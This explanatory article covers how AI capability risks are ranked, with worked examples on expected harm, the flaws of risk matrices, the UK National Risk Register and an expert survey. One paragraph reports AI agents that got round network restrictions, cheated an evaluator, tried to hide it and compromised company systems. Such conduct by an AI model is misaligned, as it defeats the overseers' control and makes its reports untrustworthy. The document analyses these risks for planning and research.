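# How AI capability risks are ranked by likelihood, severity, tractability and neglectedness

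## What is being ranked, by whom and for what decision

Ranking AI capability risks means prioritizing the dangers that come from what AI systems can do. Governments rank them to decide which emergencies to prepare for, AI developers to decide which models need stronger safeguards before release, and foundations and public research funders to decide what to fund next. Four criteria recur in these rankings. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, severity is how bad it would be, tractability is how much of the problem extra work would remove, and neglectedness is how little work others are already doing on it.

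Most of the methods come from older fields such as safety engineering, emergency planning and philanthropy. They are an awkward fit for AI because there are few past disasters to count and the models keep changing.

### The hazards

A hazard here is an AI capability together with a way it could cause harm. Four hazards come up repeatedly: cyber offence, persuasion, autonomy and help with biological weapons.

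If an AI model can coach someone through making a biological weapon, people who now lack the necessary training could become able to start an epidemic. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from the Belfer Center at Harvard, says developers and government AI institutes now treat a major biological, chemical or cyber attack by terrorists using AI as a credible concern. It is hard to assess how much practical obstacles, such as getting hold of materials, still hold novices back.

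A model that finds and exploits software flaws could let attackers break into more hospitals, banks and power companies, with less skill and in less time. This capability has improved quickly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and with no deliberately planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. The tests ran with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

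The risk from AI persuasion is harder to judge. A model that writes millions of convincing messages, each tailored to its reader, could sway elections, spread false beliefs or trick people out of their savings. AI-written text shifts people's beliefs in experiments, but at the start of 2026 real-world manipulation with AI was still not widespread.

Autonomy covers two dangers. A system that automates AI research could make every other hazard develop faster, and a system that works for long stretches without supervision might pursue aims that its operators never gave it. The extreme case of the second danger is loss of control, which the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes as a situation where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

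METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It found substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Models still do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

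Rankings of loss-of-control risk can now draw on a real incident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The UN panel's brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, treats it as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far, but gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, so anyone ranking this hazard has to supply their own estimate.

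A risk's rank also depends on how finely the list is divided. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. The categories come from an earlier review by Peter Slattery, a co-author of the expert study, and colleagues, which sorted most of 1,725 documented risks into 24 groups. One group, "dangerous capabilities", covers weapons development, cyber offence, persuasion, AI development and self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself). Because these hazards share one entry, its rank cannot show which of them is worst. Splitting a hazard, on the other hand, can lower its rank. If the top hazard on a list kills 1,000 people on average and the second kills 400, splitting the first into four equal parts of 250 puts each part below the second, even though the hazard itself has not changed.

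### From a hazard to a number

Likelihood, properly stated, is the probability that a defined harmful event happens at least once in a given period. Without the period, the figure means very little. An event with a 2% chance each year, independent from one year to the next, has about a 9.6% chance over five years (1 − 0.98⁵), so two people who agree about a danger can quote figures almost five times apart if one means a year and the other means five. Severity is the size of the harm if the event happens, measured in deaths, money or a graded scale.

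A capability on its own has neither a likelihood nor a severity. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticize much of the published work on AI risk for measuring only what models can do, when a capability score is just an input to a risk estimate. Estimating damage from results on AISI's simulated network also requires assumptions about who would attack, which targets they would choose, how well those targets defend themselves and what a successful break-in would cost.

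Expected harm combines likelihood and severity. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its harm:

E[H] = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Suppose a hypothetical hazard has, over five years, a 10% chance of killing 200 people, a 1% chance of killing 50,000 and an 89% chance of killing nobody. Expected harm is 0.10 × 200 + 0.01 × 50,000 = 20 + 500 = 520 deaths, which is an average and not one of the possible outcomes. About 96% of it comes from the rarer outcome, so a proportional error in that outcome's probability changes the total far more. If the 1% should have been 0.5%, expected harm falls to 270 deaths, whereas halving the 10% lowers it only to 510.

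Some of those deaths would be expected even without AI. Uplift is the increase in an actor's ability to cause harm that comes from using AI. If the chance of the 50,000-death attack would be 0.7% without AI and is 1% with it, AI accounts for 0.3 percentage points, or 150 of the 500 expected deaths. A single new model accounts for fewer. If attackers can already get most of the same help from competing models, releasing it might raise the chance from 1% to 1.01%, adding 5 expected deaths.

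Researchers have begun to run experiments that measure how much a particular model helps people, at least with harmless work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two models, it measures what the newer one adds over the older one, not what AI adds over no AI at all. The speed-up is also not a measure of harm, because it would matter a great deal to an attacker who is short of time but would hardly help one who lacks a laboratory.

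### Scores that look like numbers

The arithmetic above only works on a ratio scale, where zero means none and 400 is twice 200. Deaths, dollars and probabilities are all measured on ratio scales. On an ordinal scale, the numbers show only order, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but isn't necessarily twice as bad.

Saeri and colleagues gave their experts an ordinal severity scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). For physical harm, "substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" means up to 1 million deaths, and "catastrophic" means more than that. A one-step difference can therefore separate 99 victims from 100, or 50 from 500,000.

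Averaging severity scores can hide large differences in expected deaths. Suppose substantial, severe and catastrophic events score 3, 4 and 5. One hazard is certain to cause a severe event that kills 1,000 people. Another has an even chance of causing either a substantial event that kills 50 or a catastrophic one that kills 2 million. Both hazards average 4, but the first has 1,000 expected deaths and the second has about a million.

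People use graded scales often because they have nothing better, and because a scale can put deaths beside harms that have no natural unit. But harms with the same grade may not be equally severe. Saeri and colleagues group "authoritarian lock-in" with 1 million deaths as a marker of catastrophe, but acknowledge that it might belong with 100 million. Touzet and colleagues describe an intermediate method that attaches numbers to qualitative grades. Their example is the UK's National Risk Register, which places pandemics alongside cyberattacks.

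### Three decisions, three quantities

People rank risks because nobody can deal with all of them. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international guideline better known as ISO 31000, tells organisations to choose measures that fit their resources and decide the order in which to carry them out. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency, warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste scarce resources, and calls for the most urgent attention to the highest risks.

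NIST also says that if a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, for instance because catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until people can manage the risk. A ranking cannot determine when this rule applies, because some risk always ranks first, even if every risk is small. Applying the rule requires an absolute threshold, which NIST leaves each organisation to set.

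Neither document fixes which number to rank by. Saeri and colleagues credit ISO 31000 with the advice to order risks by likelihood-weighted impact and then spend effort in proportion to expected harm, but the 2018 text contains no such formula. It tells organisations to compare each risk with criteria they have set for themselves, and to balance the benefits of a measure against its costs. That seems right to leave open, since the useful number depends on who is deciding. Here are three invented hazards, again over five years:

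| Hazard | Chance of the event | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Deaths added by releasing one model | Deaths averted by $1 million more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 50,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 4% | 10,000 | 400 | 60 | 1 |
| C | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 4 |

A government planning for emergencies needs to know the total risk from each hazard, however much of it comes from AI, because it will need hospital beds and backup power whatever causes the event. Hazard A ranks first by a wide margin on expected deaths.

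A developer deciding whether to release a model, and with what safeguards, needs to know what this model would add to a world that already contains its rivals. In the table the release moves hazard A only from 2% to 2.01%, because attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere. It moves hazard B from 4% to 4.6%, because the model supplies a step that earlier systems could not. So B comes first and A comes last. METR's examination of Mythos 5.2 feeds this sort of decision, since it concerns one model at one moment before release. (It was not wholly at arm's length: Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on the final text.)

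Counting only the risk each model adds can hide a large total. If forty developers each release a model that adds 5 expected deaths to hazard A, the releases add 200 between them, yet each developer can truthfully call its own share small. A government looking at the total would see the problem, but a developer looking only at its own share would not.

A funder needs a third quantity, the benefit of one more dollar. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists, as one use of risk management, helping to allocate resources by ranking efforts to reduce risk. That ranking can differ greatly from a ranking of the risks themselves. Hazard C has a tenth of hazard A's expected deaths, yet another $1 million spent on C averts eight times as many deaths as it would if spent on A. A's cheap precautions may already have funding, or nobody may know what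 would work against it. Funders rarely have figures this precise, so many estimate the benefit from importance, tractability and neglectedness. The ranking of efforts also changes as money is spent, because once somebody has funded the cheapest projects on C, the next $1 million may do more good on B.

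## How a risk matrix works and how it misorders risks

Emergency planners rarely have an expected-harm figure for every danger they face, so many sort hazards with a risk matrix, a grid that places each hazard by a likelihood grade and a severity grade. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is a detailed example. Published in July 2026 as the public version of a classified assessment, it covers 95 risks and scenarios, including pandemics, floods and attacks on computer networks.

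### How the UK grades a risk

For each risk, the responsible government department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which describes the worst plausible version of the risk and leaves out highly unlikely variants. One scenario new in 2026 is a cyberattack on a water company. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the attacker installs destructive malware on the systems that run the company's equipment, and the company can no longer monitor or control them. Recovery could take several months.

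Departments must all give a worst case because officials might otherwise compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others, according to an older government paper on the method published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The drawback is that the grades then describe only one scenario, whereas expected harm also includes the hazard's milder and more extreme outcomes.

The department then estimates the chance that the scenario happens at least once in a set period. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets the period at two years for malicious risks, because threats change quickly, and five years for everything else. A cyberattack and a flood with the same likelihood grade therefore don't have the same chance per year. For floods and accidents, departments draw on data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they assess the attackers'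 intent, the attackers' capability and the vulnerability of the likely targets, and combine the three into a percentage.

Both likelihood and impact end up as grades from 1 to 5. These are the scales in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), with deaths and economic cost as two of the measures of impact:

| Grade | Likelihood | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
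| 1 | under 0.2% | minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The 2026 guide has the same five likelihood bands. The impact bands also appear unchanged. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a "moderate" event in the new edition means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds, the same as the 2025 limits for grade 3.

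Deaths are only part of the impact grade. Departments consider seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. In the 2025 edition, they scored each from 0 to 5 and combined the scores into one. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences drive the result. A risk can therefore reach the top grade without a large death toll. In 2026 the government raised the failure of water infrastructure to catastrophic after further analysis showed much worse effects on essential services than expected.

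According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), independently chaired panels of outside experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies then check the draft for weak evidence, unacknowledged uncertainty and inconsistent scoring. This gives some protection against a department grading its own risks too high or too low.

Finally, officials plot the risk as a dot on the grid and rate their confidence in each grade. In each risk's summary, lines extending from the dot show the uncertainty, which can be large. One of the new entries is "digital resilience failure", a mass outage like the one that followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine gives its likelihood as 1% to more than 25% and its impact as moderate to catastrophic. That range covers nine of the grid's 25 cells.

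The public grid shows the most sensitive risks only in groups, placing each group at the average of its members' grades. Like any average of ordinal scores, this position can hide a risk far deadlier than the others in its group.

### Where AI appears

AI has no place of its own on the grid because the grid is for acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or people's way of life. Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. In the 2025 edition, the government explained that estimates of probability and impact work less well for systemic, lasting risks, so its analysts study them separately, using methods from futures research and systems thinking.

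The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, has a chapter on the use and capability of AI, alongside chapters on climate change, fraud and threats from other states. Its method differs from the one used for flooding, so AI has no pair of grades to compare with those for flooding. In April 2026, some MPs asked the government to give Parliament and the public its analysis for managing chronic technology risks, including AI (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026).

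AI affects the risk matrix indirectly, because departments updating an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it or make it worse. The UK government gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can automate, speed up and make possible for less skilled people. When ministers announced seven new risks in July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) linked the new cyber risks to AI's rapid spread and growing sophistication.

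Three of those entries are for attacks, on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. All three have a likelihood of 5–25% over two years and a moderate impact, and the register's general entry for cyberattacks is in the same cell. Two entries for accidental failures, a disruption to data infrastructure and the digital resilience failure described above, are in the same likelihood band but have a significant impact, which is one grade higher.

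The grades don't show how much of the danger comes from AI, and they can stay the same when that danger changes a lot. Suppose AI raised the chance of an attack from 6% to 24%. The attack would be four times as likely, but its grade would still be 4. A further rise to 26% would move it to grade 5.

Loss of control is harder to place on the grid because it isn't just a more frequent version of a risk already there. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister who replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), did not commit to including them. He said that the government treats AI as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register. According to Jarvis, that register covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes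 loss-of-control scenarios. He gave no likelihoods or grades from it, so his answer doesn't show how the department ranks loss of control against other AI risks or against other kinds of risk, such as a pandemic. None of the additions the government described in July was a loss-of-control scenario.

The distinction between chronic and acute risks looks harder to maintain after the events of 2026. The incident in which AI agents compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems was a discrete event rather than a gradual harm. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and warned that a major one could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed for. Such an incident would be close to the register's definition of an acute risk.

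A hazard without precedents can also be placed on the grid. The UK government grades "disease X", a pandemic from an unidentified pathogen, as catastrophic with a likelihood of 5–25%. The UK Health Security Agency used a similar method in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), but decided that it wasn't appropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat and assessed scenarios based on known diseases instead. Either choice could be defended for loss of control, but only the first would place it on the grid, where planners can compare it with other emergencies.

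### Multiplying the grades

The UK government plots the two grades and stops there. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which explains the 2023 version, has no step that multiplies them. Local planners sometimes add categories. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), for example, uses the national likelihood bands and a key with four levels: low, moderate, severe and critical. Elsewhere, it is common to multiply the two grades into a score between 1 and 25 and deal with the highest-scoring risks first.

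Applied to the UK's bands, that habit can produce a very bad ranking. Here are two invented hazards:

| Hazard | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Grades | Product | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 0.9% | 1,000,000 | 2 and 5 | 10 | 9,000 |
| Attack on the power grid | 4.9% | 1,000 | 3 and 4 | 12 | 49 |

The attack ranks first, although the epidemic has about 184 times as many expected deaths. Both hazards are in the correct bands, so the error comes entirely from turning quantities into grades and multiplying the grades.

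One problem is that the top band has no upper limit, so 1,001 deaths and a million deaths both get a 5. Multiplying the grades is also the wrong operation, because the UK's scales are logarithmic. Each grade represents a likelihood or number of deaths roughly five times that of the grade below. Adding the grades is therefore equivalent to multiplying likelihood by deaths, just as adding the exponents gives 10² × 10³ = 10⁵.

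A 0.1% chance of 3,000 deaths and a 2% chance of 150 deaths both work out at 3 expected deaths. The first risk is graded 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and the second is graded 3 for both. Adding the grades gives 6 for each risk, which correctly ranks them as equal, but multiplying them gives 5 and 9. For any given sum, the product is largest when the two grades are equal, so multiplying moves rare catastrophes down the list and middling risks up it. This bias is a problem for ranking AI risks because much of the concern is about events that are unlikely and very large.

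Adding the grades only partly fixes the first example. The epidemic and the attack tie at 7, because the epidemic's grade is capped at 5.

The ranking also depends on where the designer draws the bands. UKHSA uses the same likelihood bands as the national register but different ones for deaths. Its top band starts at 5,001 deaths, and 1,000 deaths counts as moderate, grade 3. On that scale the attack scores 3 × 3 = 9 and the epidemic still scores 10, so the epidemic moves into first place even though the estimates for both hazards are unchanged. Neither set of thresholds is wrong; UKHSA chose its own to suit a register that deals only with health.

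The direction of the numbering can also change the ranking. Some organisations give the worst category a 1 and treat the lowest product as the most urgent. If the UK numbered its grades that way, the epidemic would score 4 × 1 = 4 and the attack would score 3 × 2 = 6, so the epidemic would again come first.

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2013), Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel criticized the oil and gas industry's use of risk matrices. They reviewed 30 papers from the Society of Petroleum Engineers and several risk-management standards, and found that the papers recommended matrices as best practice without discussing alternatives or weighing the pros and cons. They showed that rankings can change with the size of the bands and with the choice between an increasing and a decreasing scale. They concluded that these faults are inherent in the structure of a matrix, so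 better design can't remove them. That seems right about the grades themselves, though the faults do much more damage in some designs than in others.

### Cox's critique

In the best-known analysis of these problems, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox examined how often a matrix ranks two hazards correctly. He defined the correct ranking by likelihood multiplied by severity, which is the expected harm when a hazard has a single bad outcome.

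One of his complaints is range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. The UK register puts all three of its new cyber scenarios in the cell for a 5–25% likelihood and 41 to 200 deaths. A scenario at the bottom of that cell would have about 2 expected deaths (5% × 41), and one at the top would have 50 (25% × 200). One of the three attacks could therefore have about 24 times as many expected deaths as another, and the grid would not show the difference.

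Risks in the top row can differ far more in severity. Disease X is in the same cell as the failure of water infrastructure. In the pandemic scenario, up to half the UK population, or about 34 million people, falls ill. If only one in a thousand of those 34 million died, there would be about 34,000 deaths, which is 34 times the 1,000 at which the top band begins.

Cox's second complaint is poor resolution. A matrix orders two hazards reliably only if the *smallest* risk that fits one rating is at least as large as the *largest* risk that fits the other. The smallest possible matrix, two by two, shows how rarely this happens. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and each scale is split at 0.5. Hazards that are high on both are rated high risk, those that are low on both are rated low, and those in the two mixed cells are rated medium.

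Any high risk has a product of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and any low risk has a product of at most 0.25, so the matrix always orders those two correctly. A medium risk can have a product anywhere from 0 to 0.5, which overlaps both other ranges. If hazards are spread evenly over the square, a quarter of them are high and a quarter are low, so the chance that a random pair contains one of each is 2 × ¼ × ¼, or one in eight. For the other seven pairs in eight, the ratings either tie or give an order that might be wrong. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of pairs, for example less than 10%.

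The matrix ranks some of the ambiguous pairs in the wrong order. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.45 is rated medium, while one with 0.55 on both scales is rated high, even though the first has the larger product (about 0.43, compared with 0.30). This can happen even when likelihood and severity are independent and evenly spread. The blog Eight to Late (2009) describes this as seriously counter-intuitive and explains it by going through Cox's proof.

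*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) also repeats an engineering example from Cox, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military safety standard, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the small one is rated a medium risk because its severity is negligible, while the large one is rated high. Over a week, the small leak loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one. The top frequency band has no upper limit, so a leak that happens hundreds of times a week gets the same frequency rating as one that happens once a week.

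The most damaging result concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Return to the small matrix and suppose, as Cox did, that every hazard lies on the line

likelihood = 0.75 − severity.

A hazard with a severity of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.65 is low on one scale and high on the other, so it counts as medium. Its severity multiplied by its likelihood is 0.065. A hazard with a severity of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.15 also counts as medium, and its product is 0.09. A hazard with 0.375 on both scales is below the cut on each, so it counts as low, even though its product of 0.141 is the largest of the three.

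Hazards on the line with a severity between 0.25 and 0.5 are all rated low, and their products of likelihood and severity lie between 0.125 and 0.141. The others are all rated medium, and their products are below 0.125. Every hazard rated low is therefore worse than every hazard rated medium. Cox called this "worse than useless", because someone choosing the worse of a low and a medium hazard would be right half the time by tossing a coin and never by following the matrix.

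More severe hazards are often less likely, though the relationship isn't exact. Fraud happens every day and each case does limited damage, while an engineered pandemic would be very rare and could kill millions. The UK's 2026 grid shows no catastrophic events with a likelihood above 25%. The worse versions of a single hazard are also usually less likely, so whoever writes the worst-case scenario has a good deal of influence over the hazard's rank.

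Suppose officials are grading an AI-assisted attack on hospitals. They put the chance of a version that kills about 50 people at 6%, one that kills 500 at 0.9% and one that kills 5,000 at 0.15%. The first version gets 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, which multiply to 12. The second gets 2 and 4, for a score of 8, and the third gets 1 and 5, for a score of 5. Any of the three could be the plausible worst case, depending on how unlikely a version has to be before a department leaves it out. A department that picked the deadliest version would get the lowest score, although that version has the most expected deaths (7.5, against 3 for the first). The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review of the UK's method, includes considering a range of scenarios among its principles for good practice. Grading a second or third version of this attack would at least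 show officials that the score depends on which version they choose.

Cox also objected that a red cell doesn't show how much it would cost to reduce the risk, or how far that spending would reduce it. This matters to anyone who uses a matrix to divide up a budget.

### The defence of matrices

Matrices remain popular even though they can misorder risks. They are easy to learn, and they let officials put a heatwave, a bank failure and a cyberattack on one page without first agreeing on how many pounds a death is worth. Departments also have to write down a scenario and defend its grade in front of other people.

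Talbot (2018), a practitioner who replied to Cox, accepted that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when their users are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. Better training and outside review would help with these failings, and the UK's expert panels are an attempt at this. But these measures wouldn't prevent the reversals above, which occur even when honest people grade every hazard correctly.

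A stronger point in favour of matrices is that they can be very useful when likelihood and severity are positively correlated, the opposite of Cox's worst case, as Cox wrote in a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer. The small matrix shows why. If every hazard has the same value on both scales, those above 0.5 are rated high and have products above 0.25, and those below 0.5 are rated low and have products below 0.25, so the matrix never reverses a pair. An organisation whose frequent accidents also tend to be its serious ones can trust its matrix to find the ones that matter most. In the same passage, however, Cox warned that negative correlation may be common in practice.

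Logarithmic bands help as well. Cox's figures for random pairs depend on how hazards are spread, and a scale with equal steps is a poor match for hazards whose death tolls run from one to a million. In a simplified version of the UK grid, every band spans a factor of five and hazards are spread evenly over the 25 cells. Each cell then covers a 25-fold range of expected deaths, and two hazards are certain to be in the right order whenever the sums of their grades differ by 2 or more, which is true of about 61% of random pairs. The figure for the real UK register would be different, because its risks aren't evenly spread and its top impact band is open-ended. Even so, adding grades on a logarithmic grid ranks risks much more reliably than multiplying them or using equal steps.

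How much the order matters also depends on what the matrix is for. The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool, not a prediction, and much of the planning doesn't depend on exact ranks. Many emergencies have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or a loss of power, so the government maintains stockpiles and response teams that it can use whatever the cause. If two risks both require backup generators, which is listed first makes little difference. The order matters much more to a developer deciding which capability to test for, or a funder with money for only one programme.

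Some researchers have also recommended risk matrices to AI developers. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries and suggested how companies could use them when trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across a very wide range of tasks. They suggested checklists and risk matrices for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They presented this as a straightforward first step, and cautioned that the ten techniques would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI.

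A company that takes up the suggestion would benefit from keeping the estimates behind its grades. UK departments already estimate a percentage for each scenario before converting it to a score from 1 to 5, and choosing a severity band for deaths requires at least a rough estimate of the death toll. Anyone with both figures can multiply them to get the expected number of deaths. The result will be uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but an error of that size would not be enough to rank a 0.9% chance of a million deaths below a 4.9% chance of a thousand.

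## What experts say when asked to score AI risks

Most AI risks have no historical record like the decades of river data available for grading floods, so researchers who want to compare them usually ask experts. Saeri and colleagues, a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed experts in late 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The experts rated 24 separate risks on the same scale, whereas earlier surveys had mostly covered how dangerous AI is as a whole.

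### How the panel worked

The team ran a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the scores and read each other's comments, along with summaries written by an AI model. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to the most senior person on the panel, and the comments let people who have misread a question correct themselves. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

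Each expert scored only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of experts per risk ranges from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. According to MIT FutureTech, the MIT research group that worked on the study, experts were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years. They answered by spreading 100 points across five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. The threshold for catastrophe is 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest severity level that any of those harms would reach.

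They did all this twice, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

### The scores

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average chance of catastrophic harm of at least 10% by 2030. These are the five that Saeri and colleagues list as most severe:

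| Risk | Severity index (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 7% |

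"Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The last figure for false information comes from a news article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

The intervals are wide and overlap. The team calculated them by resampling the experts, so they show how much an average might change if the team had surveyed different but similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that the whole group is wrong. The half-point difference between the top two risks isn't meaningful, and even the gap between dangerous capabilities and power centralization could easily be due to chance.

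With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stay above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm are at 12%. Power centralization is at 11%, as is the combined risk of inequality and unemployment. All 24 risks remain at 5% or higher. The largest drops are about 10 points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's own.

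A risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 13%, as Saeri and colleagues point out, so the largest falls don't necessarily show which risks are easiest to reduce. Dangerous capabilities and false information fall by similar proportions (44% and about 45%), although their absolute falls differ. Competitive dynamics still stands out, with a proportional fall of nearly 60%. Environmental harm, which PPC Land puts at 17% under business as usual, falls by only about 30%.

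It is also unclear which measures the experts had in mind. For dangerous capabilities, one listed controls on computing power, compulsory testing before release and incident reporting. For competitive dynamics, another imagined developers setting up a jointly owned insurance company and using it to police one another. A third, writing about misalignment, expected much of the benefit to come from slowing down AI progress, which many people would not call pragmatic. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short because they worried that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor experts on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew, and because their pilot testers had understood the phrase as realistic near-term measures. Those are fair reasons, but with such a short description a government can't tell which policy would produce a ten-point fall.

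### What the severity index hides

The severity index is a weighted average of the five levels, numbered 1 to 5. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

This treats an ordinal scale as if its steps were equal. Moving ten points from negligible to minor adds 0.10 to the index, and so does moving ten points from severe to catastrophic. In dollar terms, the first move is from a loss below $10,000 to one below $1 million, while the second is from a loss of at most $10 billion to one of at least $100 billion.

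This is how three risks can tie at 3.49 even though their chances of catastrophe are 21.5%, 21.0% and 16.6%. Without the points assigned to catastrophe, the average is 3.19 for competitive dynamics and 3.08 for dangerous capabilities. Slightly worse outcomes in the middle of the scale for competitive dynamics offset its lower chance of catastrophe, a difference of about five percentage points.

Replacing the grades with dollar amounts breaks the tie. For illustration, the values used here are the logarithmic midpoints of the two dollar bands, $1 trillion for a catastrophic outcome and $1 billion for a severe one. A 21.5% chance of catastrophe adds $215 billion to the expected loss. The remaining 78.5% of the probability adds less than $1 billion even if all of it is on "severe", so the expected loss depends almost entirely on the chance of catastrophe.

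| Risk | Place on the severity index | Illustrative expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | joint 1st | $215 billion |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | joint 1st | $210 billion |
| Power centralization | 4th | $180 billion |
| Environmental harm | outside the top five | about $170 billion |
| Misalignment | outside the top five | about $170 billion |
| Competitive dynamics | joint 1st | $166 billion |
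| Governance failure | outside the top five | about $140 billion |
| False information | 5th | $128 billion |

(The misalignment figure is calculated from its fall of 8 points to 9%.) Competitive dynamics no longer ties for first and drops behind power centralization. False information falls from fifth to eighth at best, since some risks missing from the table might also rank above it. Dangerous capabilities scores about 1% higher than false information on the index, but its expected loss is 68% higher.

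Other dollar values would change the totals, but competitive dynamics would catch up with dangerous capabilities and restore the tie at the top only if a catastrophe cost no more than about 11 times as much as a severe outcome. That is close to the lowest ratio the scale allows, because its smallest catastrophic loss is 10 times its largest severe loss.

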